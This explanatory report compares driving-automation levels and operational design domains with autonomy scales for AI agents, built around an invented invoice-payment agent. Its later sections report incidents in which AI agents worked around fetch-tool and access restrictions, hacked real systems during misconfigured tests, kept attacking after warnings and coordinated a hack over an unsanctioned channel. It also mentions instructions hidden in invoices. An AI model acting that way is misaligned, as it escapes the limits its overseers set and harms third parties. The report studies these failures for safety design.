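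Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried to grade agents by reading their code, which is cheaper and safer than running them. They scored the autonomy of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions available, the environment, how the agents' interactions are organised, human involvement, and how easily people can monitor the system. Some of this is easy to find in the code. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Eight of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for actions, because their agents could run arbitrary code. Seven got the highest autonomy score for human involvement, because their agents never consult the user.

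Three raters agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to assess. The low agreement on actions is a serious problem because the available actions largely determine how much harm an agent can do. Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge that code inspection misses behaviour that appears only in use. For the invoice agent, a rater would find a ready-made payment tool and score it "middle", whether the typical payment was £50 or £5 million.

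### The invoice agent's grades

None of these researchers graded the invoice agent, and some of the placements below are debatable, but they follow the published definitions.

| Scale | What it grades | Invoice agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | User's role | Level 4 of 5 | The clerk only approves exceptions |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Share of tasks done alone | A.3 or A.4, out of A.5 | It pays matched invoices alone but needs a decision on the others |
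| *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* | Independence, including knowing when to hand over | Probably Level 2, out of 5 | It hands over when a fixed rule applies, without judging its own limits |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Model's control of the program | Fourth of 5 | It chooses its steps but uses only tools that people wrote |
| Interface | User's control, with scope and access | Levels 1–2 or Level 4, out of 5 | The job is narrow, but the user supervises little of it |
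| Zheng and colleagues | Capability | C3, out of C5 | It follows an established procedure |
| Zheng and colleagues | Permission | A4, out of A5 | It makes payments that nobody approves and that are hard to reverse |

The disagreements get worse if the company changes the arrangement. Suppose it removes the clerk and lets the agent settle the exceptions too. The agent rises to Level 5 on Feng's scale, but stays at Level 2 on Mirsky's and fourth on Mitchell's. Suppose instead that the clerk approves every payment, but the agent may write its own scripts to read badly formatted invoices. The agent rises to the top of Mitchell's scale, but stays where it was or falls on Feng's, because Feng and colleagues rate an agent that must consult the user before each action as having low autonomy. Both changes plausibly affect the company's risk, but neither Feng's scale nor Mitchell's counts both as increases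 in autonomy.

On Zheng's pair of scales, the agent has too much permission, which is the most practical answer for the company. A C3 system may not go above A3, so the company would have to get a person's approval for payments or limit the damage, for example with a delay during which the clerk could cancel. This is sensible advice, but the ceiling is a strange reason for it. A standing order at a bank has no capability at all in Zheng's sense, yet it pays without approval and is safe because it can do so little.

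Liu and colleagues, whose risk framework uses Feng's levels as one input, rated a typical invoice-payment agent Level 3 and medium risk. But they gave it the lowest score for the actions it can take, although in their rubric that score is only for agents that read or advise. Under the rubric as written, the agent's authority to make payments would probably earn the highest score and, by itself, put the agent in the high risk tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, but this example suggests a larger problem than marginal differences of opinion.

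### Attempts to grade real products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to grade agents on the market. It covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents, selected from 95 candidates, and records 45 items of information about each as of 31 December 2025, using Feng's levels for autonomy. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so the grades describe how companies present their products.

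General chat assistants were mostly at Levels 1 to 3, because they do one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. Browser agents, which operate websites for the user, were at Levels 4 and 5. Perplexity's Comet, for example, gave users little opportunity to intervene once a task had started. Business platforms, where customers build their own agents, had separate ranges for the design process and the finished agent. With HubSpot's Breeze, the customer is closely involved in designing an agent (Levels 1 to 3), but the finished agent can be at Level 5 if a change in the data triggers it.

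Many products therefore had no single level. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, covered Levels 2 to 4, depending on the request. Staufer and colleagues also had to translate between scales to decide which agents to include, and treated Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to Feng's Level 2, where user and agent plan and work together. The invoice agent arguably meets the definition of A.3 but is at Level 4 on Feng's scale, so the two scales do not convert reliably.

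The index revealed more about disclosure. It had eight safety items for each of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four responded with substantive comments. Companies may have done testing that they did not publish, but a buyer who saw Comet graded at Levels 4 to 5 would have found no published safety evaluation of it.

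Software developers have also made ladders for their own use. The best known is Steve Yegge's, which *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes as a single number for how far a developer has come in working with AI and trusting an agent. Osmani, a software engineer, thinks it worked fairly well until developers began running many agents at once. He proposes separate axes for how far a developer lets a single agent go and how many agents the developer coordinates. He then combines the axes into one ladder of six levels because, he argues, coordination matters only near the top. The ladder starts with autocomplete (Level 0), followed by an agent that asks before doing anything consequential, one that completes a bounded task, and one that keeps working until it meets a measurable goal. Above these, the developer delegates to many agents in parallel.

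In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide from the software company PostHog, Yoon (2026) assigns the autonomy level to the task rather than the model. The level depends on whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo. If both are true, the agent can work alone, and if neither is, it should only assist. When a PostHog engineer had an agent rewrite a program that handles every database query at the company, he barely read the code because he could check its output automatically. A mistake would have been serious, so the company first ran the new program in the background and then switched over in stages.

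Yoon's questions lead to different levels of autonomy for different invoices. A mismatch between an invoice and an order is easy to check, but money sent to the wrong account is hard to recover, so the agent could do the work with a final check before payment. A forged invoice that matches a real order is also hard to check, so the agent should only assist. The company cannot tell in advance which kind it has received, which is an argument for judging the task by its worst likely case.

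### What carries over from driving

The human's role carries over well from driving automation to AI agents. Feng's levels, the OECD's levels and Zheng's permission scale all define what a person does while the system runs, as J3016 does, and none requires the person to understand the model. Osmani and Yoon also assign levels to pieces of work rather than to agents, much as SAE classifies features rather than cars.

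The agent scales have no equivalent of the driving task. SAE could say precisely who does what because it had first defined the work to be divided. Interface lists this gap among its open questions. British law protects people in self-driving cars from liability when they cannot control the steering, acceleration or braking, but nobody has established which controls would matter in the same way for an agent.

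One could write such a definition for a single job. Paying an invoice, for example, means confirming that the goods arrived and who should get the money, deciding to pay, and sending the payment. Accounts departments have long divided these duties between people to prevent fraud. But a general-purpose agent might pay an invoice and then redraft a contract, and no short list of duties covers both.

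SAE leaves the choice of destination outside the driving task, but the agent scales include long-term planning, which is close to choosing a destination. At Feng's Level 1 the user does this planning, and by Level 3 the agent does much of it. Feng and colleagues leave open where long-term planning ends and short-term planning begins. If a manager tells an agent to reduce the company's costs and it starts paying suppliers late, it has arguably chosen a destination, and the manager may not realise that the job included that choice.

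Cars also change level during a trip, but the driver normally switches a feature on and knows which one it is. A chat product can go from answering a question to acting on a website within the same conversation, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate when a request will have real consequences. Osmani considers it normal for a developer to move between levels several times during one task. A grade assigned when a company buys the product is therefore a poor guide to what the agent may do at a given moment.

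A driver also has only one car, whereas Osmani reports that some developers may already be running hundreds or thousands of agents. Someone who nominally approves everything those agents do has a very different job from the clerk with one invoice agent. The approver can also be another AI system. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as a person or another AI system, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex can pass some approvals to a separate reviewing agent. If a second agent took over the clerk's decisions, the invoice agent could stay at Level 4 with no person involved. Grading each agent separately can also understate what they do together. In ExxonMobil's data-repair system, the individual agents are at C3, but Zheng and colleagues grade the whole system C4 because the agents can plan and carry out a larger job together.

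Defenders of the scales concede much of this. Interface acknowledges that cars operate in a more bounded domain than agents, that British regulators authorise self-driving cars while nobody authorises agents, and that researchers still have no good way to measure an agent's level. It argues that the levels would still help. A court deciding whether someone took reasonable care has to know what that person could control, and a shared classification gives it a starting point. If the law treated agents with approvals and other controls differently, developers would also have a reason to add those controls. Zheng and colleagues make a more modest case from experience. They say that reviews include lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers, so the scheme has to be simple enough for all of them to use, and that phrases such as "eyes on" have helped them communicate.

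This reply is convincing when a grade includes the scale, the task and the settings, much as SAE pairs a level with an operational design domain. An auditor who reads "Level 4 on Feng's scale for supplier payments, with a clerk approving every change of bank details" knows which approvals to look for in the log. If the label is only "Level 4 agent", a buyer cannot tell whether the number refers to what the agent can do, what it is allowed to do or what the buyer must do.

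## Setting the conditions under which a car or an agent may act alone

A shuttle on a fenced track and a taxi in city traffic can both be Level 4. SAE International therefore describes a feature by its operational design domain as well as its level.

One example of a domain in J3016 is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a lorry that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and along a fixed route. All of a domain's conditions must hold at once. A feature for slow motorway traffic in fair weather is outside its domain when the traffic is moving fast, even if the weather is fair.

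### Writing a domain down

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to specify a domain in detail. It grew out of *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a specification from BSI, the British standards body. BSI withdrew that specification in March 2025 and replaced it with *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard.

ISO sorts the conditions into three groups:

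- *Scenery* is whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions, signs, road surfaces and roadworks. Traffic lights count as scenery even though they change.
- *Environmental conditions* include temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and the vehicle's data connection.
- *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

Makers define a domain by stating which of these conditions they include, exclude or allow only in combination with others. ISO wants the boundaries to be objective. Engineers can measure a rainfall limit given in millimetres per hour, and testers can reproduce it, whereas "no heavy rain" is a matter of opinion.

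The road may still differ from the specification. ISO uses the term *target operational domain* for the conditions where a company will deploy its vehicles, and *current operational domain* for the conditions around a vehicle at this moment. ISO is not entirely consistent about whether the designed domain covers the target domain. In one passage it expects full coverage, and in another it expects the target domain often to be larger. The sensible reading is that designers aim for full coverage but usually fall short. ISO accepts that no written domain will include everything that can occur on a real road, so the vehicle needs a fallback for whatever its makers left out. Testers should also try scenarios at and beyond the boundary of the designed domain, to check that the system switches off where it should.

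People outside a company cannot tell from a domain's boundary whether the company set it for technical or commercial reasons, but the reason matters to them. A taxi service might end at a river because the company expects few customers on the far side, in which case a car that strays across the bridge will probably cope. The service map would look the same if the service ended there because the sensors work badly on the bridge, but then the car might not cope.

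### Reaching the edge

ISO left monitoring out of its standard, so manufacturers have to work out how a vehicle detects that it is leaving its domain. Broadly, the system measures current conditions, compares them with the domain it was designed for and starts its response while it can still drive. It can easily predict some changes, such as the end of a motorway that a map shows many miles ahead, but others, such as a bank of fog, give little warning.

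SAE's example is a Level 3 motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. On a short stretch where the lines have worn away, it keeps driving by using its digital map and the position of the car in front. SAE does not necessarily count such a brief lapse as an exit from the domain. Later the lines disappear for longer, and the feature prompts the person to take over. The makers therefore have to decide how long a condition may fail before the feature hands over, avoiding constant handovers while still leaving the person enough time to take over.

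How a Level 4 system reaches a minimal risk condition depends on the failure and the surroundings. The car may stop in its lane, pull onto the hard shoulder or drive back to a depot, and SAE allows for a strategy that weighs the risks of continuing, leaving the road and stopping where it is. "Minimal" is relative, since a car stopped in a live lane at night is still in danger, but possibly less than if it had kept moving.

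The car also needs working equipment to get that far. In SAE's examples, one Level 4 vehicle loses its main power supply and uses a backup, and another switches to a spare computing module. If the backup fails too, the vehicle can only stop where it is, which SAE does not count as fallback. A company that promises Level 4 therefore has to pay for backup equipment that most trips never need.

### How Waymo widened its domain

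Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, first opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads are wide and it seldom rains. It later expanded to San Francisco, which has steep hills, fog and dense traffic, and then to Los Angeles. For years the public service stayed off freeways. Waymo carried its own employees on them for nearly two years before it offered freeway trips to some passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in November 2025. That year it also announced plans to expand to Denver and Detroit, which meant preparing for snow.

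A new city may present mostly familiar conditions, but a new type of road can change how safe the fallback is. A taxi that stops on a residential street is usually a nuisance, whereas one that stops in a freeway lane may be hit at 65 mph. A car also has to handle conditions in combination, so success on dry freeways and on snowy side streets does not prove that it can handle a snowy freeway.

Regulators can set narrower limits, as California has for Waymo on freeways.

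### An operating domain for the invoice agent

The company with the invoice agent could define a domain in much the same way. The figures here are invented and assume a company that pays about 95 invoices each working day.

| Condition | Limit | Sign that the agent is leaving its domain |
|---|---|---|
| Payees | Approved suppliers whose bank details have not changed for 30 days | A new supplier, or a new account number on an invoice |
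| Amounts | £5,000 per payment and £150,000 a day | A larger invoice, or a daily total near the limit |
| Volume | 200 payments a day | A sudden rise in invoices |
| Systems | The invoice mailbox, purchase orders, delivery records and the bank's payment service | A task that needs any other system |
| Data sources | Account numbers only from the company's own supplier records | An email or invoice containing what looks like an instruction to the agent |
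| Hours | 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. on working days, with a clerk on duty | The end of the shift, or a clerk who does not respond |

A £300 payment to a familiar supplier on a Sunday is outside this domain, just as fast traffic is outside the domain of a traffic-jam feature.

Some of the limits are business choices. The agent can probably match a £50,000 invoice as well as a £500 one, but the company set the ceiling at £5,000 based on how much it is willing to lose through one mistake. It could raise the ceiling after buying insurance, without changing the agent.

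The company could check last year's invoices against the domain to find out what it leaves out. It would probably find credit notes, part deliveries, invoices in euros and a supplier that changed its name after a merger. For each, somebody has to decide whether to widen the domain or send the invoice to the clerk.

The company also has to decide what enforces the limits. If they are written only in the agent's instructions, the agent has to keep itself within them while doing the work. The company could instead set the payment service to reject any transfer that is too large, too late in the day or addressed to an unlisted account. This is much safer, but it only works for limits that a simple rule can check, and no simple rule reliably recognises an instruction hidden in an invoice.

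### Stopping halfway through a payment

To pay an invoice, the agent sends an instruction to the bank, waits for confirmation and marks the invoice as paid in the company's accounts. Suppose the clerk presses the off-switch after the bank has accepted the instruction but before the agent has updated the accounts. The money has gone, but the invoice still appears unpaid, so the clerk or the restarted agent may pay it again. Marking the invoice as paid first does not help, because if the agent stops before contacting the bank, the supplier gets nothing and the accounts show no problem.

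A dropped connection causes similar trouble. If the agent sends a payment instruction and gets no reply, it cannot tell whether the bank never received the instruction or the reply was lost. It may pay twice if it tries again, but the payment may never be made if it doesn't.

Programmers have a standard remedy for this. Before contacting the bank, the agent records what it is about to do under a unique reference, then sends that reference with the instruction. A bank that supports such references pays only once, even if the instruction arrives twice. After an interruption, the clerk or the agent looks up every unfinished reference and corrects the accounts.

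A minimal risk condition for this agent could then have four parts:

- The agent starts no new payments.
- The bank has confirmed each payment already under way, or the payment is on a list for the clerk to check.
- The remaining invoices are waiting in a queue.
- The agent's access to the bank has expired, because an idle program that can still move money is not in a stable state.

How the agent should stop depends on why it is stopping. At the end of a shift, it can finish the current payment first. If an invoice shows a new account number, it should stop before it sends anything. If an outsider seems to have taken control of the agent, a person or a separate program has to cut off its access immediately and deal with any half-finished payment afterwards. This last case resembles a car stopping in its lane after its driving system fails, because in both cases the system can no longer carry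 out its own fallback.

The company can also give the agent an easier place to stop. Zheng and colleagues regard a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository, which stores earlier versions, as reversible, and commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. A completed bank transfer is closer to the chemical process. If the company holds approved payments for an hour before sending them to the bank, the agent can stop at any time during that hour and the clerk can still cancel them. This delays every payment by an hour, which few suppliers would notice.

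### Published proposals for agent domains

Zheng and colleagues already use something like an operating domain at A4, their permission level for agents that work within preset limits without step-by-step approval. They expect failures at this level to come more often from mistakes in design or specification than in execution. The written limits are therefore very important, but the scheme has no list of conditions comparable to ISO's. They also note that a less capable system may get more freedom if its scope is narrow enough, as with the airport shuttle. However, their own ceilings tie maximum permission to capability, which allows little of this.

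*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a more detailed template, a single table in which security teams record what their AI agents may do. Each row covers one workflow and lists the agent's level of autonomy, the person who answers for its actions, the point at which someone can approve or reverse them, the harm that remains possible, and the events that prompt the team to reconsider the decision. Zeltser adapts the autonomy levels from SAE's but assigns them separately to each kind of action. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion could permanently destroy a genuine message, so reading and deleting need different levels.

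Each row also has an expiry date, which has no equivalent in J3016 and seems a good addition for agents, because their models and tools change often. The template is weaker on conditions. Zeltser suggests that the same columns would suit an agent that pays invoices, but no column is specifically for amounts, payees or hours, so a company could fill in the whole row without stating them.

Many organisations have no written limits on their use of AI. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security-training organisation, in which 41 per cent of organisations reported using generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy. Another 39 per cent reported using it informally, with no policy.

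### Why software is harder to bound

An agent that handles email or web pages constantly reads text written by strangers, and any of it could be an attack. A car mostly deals with conditions that nobody creates to fool it, such as fog. People do sometimes interfere with driverless vehicles. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled some by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

The software developer Willison (2026) describes how this threatens ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which can have private information about the user, read a hostile web page, and leak information through the web addresses it opens. Anthropic had therefore restricted Claude's page-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, but Ayush Paul found a hole in this design. Developers who build on Claude can also give the tool a list of permitted websites,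 which Willison considers much stronger protection. Such a list is the nearest thing an agent has to a boundary on a map. It would stop the invoice agent from fetching pages on an attacker's site, but forged invoices would still arrive through the mailbox, which must be inside the domain for the agent to do its job.

Connections between tools are another difficulty. A map shows which streets join, but a list of an agent's tools does not show everything the agent can reach with them. Many systems send password-reset links by email, so an agent with permission to read a mailbox may also be able to log in somewhere else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services, which give a web page a second, shorter address, to get around limits in its fetch tool.

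Anthropic disclosed three other kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the server belonged to a university, the form contained an invented tip to a police department, and the fee was for a state agency's database.

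These cases differ from a car's failures at the edge of its domain. A car that drives into thick fog has misjudged the conditions, whereas Claude, when it got the data without the token or the fee, had met a restriction and found a way around it. The police form needed no workaround because such forms are open to the public. The only boundary there was what the people running Claude intended, and a list of permitted websites would have turned that intention into a limit.

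Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, but Rijo points out that it published neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that agents work around limits, but it doesn't show how often they do. Most of the cases were found late, in a review of old transcripts that began in July 2026, whereas a car has to detect that it has left its permitted conditions while it is still driving.

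An agent can also be wrong about which environment it is in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In ISO's terms, the designed domain was a simulation and the current domain was the real world. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* compares how three models responded. One eventually stopped by itself, another kept treating the real systems as simulated, and an older model carried on after recognising that its target might be real.

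The older model's behaviour suggests that detecting an exit from the permitted conditions is not enough to stop an agent. A follow-up experiment supports this. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. A Level 4 car is built to start a fallback when it detects an exit, but a general-purpose agent's response may depend on how the model weighs the warning against its task.

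Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because the models had been told to carry out a cyberattack and ran without the safeguards of the released versions. It also searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This is fairly strong evidence that the worst cases are rare, although an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

A correctly configured test produced similar problems. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The exercise asked for hacking and had the cyber safeguards switched off, so the result is a poor guide to how an invoice agent would behave.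 It does show that a boundary is weak when it is set only in the task description and the network allows much more.

Limits written for one agent may also fail when several work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

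A company has more control over its agent's surroundings than a carmaker has over road conditions such as rain, because it can choose what the agent connects to. If the invoice agent can reach the company's money only through a payment service that rejects unlisted accounts, and it cannot edit the list, it has a firmer boundary than any taxi has. An agent that can browse the web and run code has no such boundary. Its owner cannot list in advance everything it might reach, and so has to rely partly on the agent to stop in the right place.

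## The human who supervises or takes over

A Level 2 driver supervises the car throughout the trip, while a Level 3 driver only has to be ready to take over on request. In both cases, safety depends partly on someone who has very little to do most of the time. Researchers and accident investigators have studied how well people perform in this role, and some of their findings also apply to people who approve the actions of AI agents.

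### A takeover, second by second

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for a Level 3 handover. Many countries use it to approve cars, although the United States does not. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

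The car has to monitor the driver even when it needs no help. It must detect at least two signs within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it cannot, it warns the driver, and within 15 seconds it issues a *transition demand*, the formal request to take over. It also does so if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Under these rules, a driver could watch a film on the car's own screen but could not sleep.

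Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h when it detects unexpected roadworks, and the driver is watching a film:

| Time after the demand starts | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and stops the film. It keeps driving and may slow down. |
| By 4 seconds | The warning becomes stronger and includes vibration. |
| Any time | The driver takes hold of the wheel. The system switches off once it confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. |
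| From 10 seconds | If the driver has not responded, the car may begin to stop by itself, with its hazard lights on. |
| About 19 seconds | The car is stationary. |

The last row assumes the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal maximum for this manoeuvre, travelling about 520 metres before stopping. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop the car before the exit if nobody responds. After a severe failure, the system may start stopping the car immediately.

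Ten seconds is too long to wait in an emergency. The regulation requires the sensors of a car travelling at 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. If a collision is imminent, the system itself must brake or steer away. The regulation is stricter than SAE's definition of Level 3, which does not require a car to stop safely when the driver ignores a request.

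### How quickly drivers respond

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on handovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent. The review cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

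Ten seconds is well above the overall average, but a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. In one experiment on non-urgent takeovers, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In a study of urgent takeovers that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. In another study, drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds if they were young and 4.33 seconds if they were older.

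A driver can start steering before understanding the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. Another study found that drivers were most aware of their surroundings with 16 to 30 seconds' notice. But drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm, so Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will need and add a safety margin. This would help slow drivers if the car could identify them before the handover.

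Many of these experiments used simulators. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, instead collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers on real roads from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 features. They removed planned manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes, which left 6,206 takeovers. Drivers who braked or steered had usually begun before the system switched off, which suggests that many were paying attention.

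In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time left before a potential collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. In the cases where the driver braked, this time reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The danger can therefore peak after the human has taken control, so a safety assessment that ends at the handover misses part of the risk. These figures don't show that the drivers were worse than the software, because a gap that is already closing keeps shrinking until someone brakes hard enough.

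Some cars give drivers almost no time to take over. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars drifting out of their lanes issued a takeover request about half a second before they crossed the line. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly have responded too late.

### What Google's employees did

In autumn 2012 Google let employees outside its self-driving team use its automated Lexus cars on the freeway part of their commute. As Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) recounts, the volunteers signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew a camera was filming them. They found the commute less tiring but did not keep their promise. While the car was travelling at 65 mph, one turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone.

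Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that would never need them to take over. John Krafcik, later Waymo's chief executive, said that drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". According to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, Google decided this a couple of days after filming an employee asleep behind the wheel. In a later speech quoted in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Krafcik argued that the better a driver-assistance system becomes, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

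The trial lasted only a few weeks, and Waymo's account doesn't include how many of the volunteers stopped paying attention. The company also had a commercial reason to publicize the trial, since it was selling the alternative. Still, the volunteers were employees who knew they were on camera, and ordinary owners would probably behave no better.

Waymo could not avoid the problem completely, because it still needed people to supervise its cars during testing. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* reports that in 2018 a test driver apparently fell asleep after about an hour on the road, switched the system off by pressing the accelerator, and hit the central barrier.

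### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a Level 4 system, and an operator in the driver's seat was supervising it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

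- *5.6 seconds before impact*, the system detected the pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly.
- *About 6 seconds before impact*, the operator looked down towards her phone, and she kept looking down for roughly five seconds.
- *1.2 seconds before impact*, the system recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It was also not to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a crash it could no longer prevent.
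- *About 1 second before impact*, the operator looked up. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to prevent the crash or make it less severe. The operator's phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

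The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Research in aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring has found the same effect. People become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so improving the software can make its supervisor less reliable.

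Uber had also weakened other protections. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one, who now had to watch the road and record events on a tablet. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at operators. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between the radars. In Volvo's simulations, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement.

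After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, limited each person to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the live monitoring began to address the problem, but it did not measure how much they improved attention. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver has noticed a pedestrian. The agency had already identified inattention and overreliance in two crashes of cars with Level 2 features, and after the first it recommended that six manufacturers improve how they detect driver inattention.

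### Level 3 cars on the market

Carmakers that chose Level 3 mostly began with slow traffic on motorways. Honda leased about 100 cars with a Level 3 traffic-jam feature in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz obtained German approval for its Drive Pilot feature in December 2021 and began selling it the next year, with a limit of 60 km/h. BMW followed in 2024. Mercedes raised its limit to 95 km/h in 2025, but in January 2026 it left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class saloon, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025 for use on specified roads, one limited to 50 km/h and the other to 80 km/h.

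Level 3 was still rare at the start of 2026, almost five years after Honda's launch. It is commercially difficult because it needs backup equipment and the ability to handle emergencies alone, yet for years it let drivers stop watching the road only in slow traffic. A hands-free Level 2 feature is cheaper and works at full motorway speed, although the driver has to keep watching the road.

### Remote assistance

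A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, but people elsewhere may still help it. In *remote assistance*, a person gives a driverless vehicle advice or information without driving it. For example, a car that finds its street closed can send images to an assistant, who tells it which way is open. The word "driverless" therefore describes the vehicle accurately but gives little indication of how much human labour the service needs.

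Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, said in November 2023 that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex urban areas. At 3 per cent, one assistant could in theory support about 33 cars if no two of them needed help at once.

Many cars can need help at once for the same reason, so a service that needs very little help on an average day may sometimes need a great deal. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction whose lights were out as a four-way stop, but some of them first sent an assistant a request for confirmation. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood still in the road.

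### How people supervise agents

An AI agent can also stop and ask a person for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code. By default, Claude Code at the time required users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those with around 750 sessions.

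More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But the number of interruptions doesn't show how many mistakes users missed. Users who no longer approve each action also have more occasion to interrupt.

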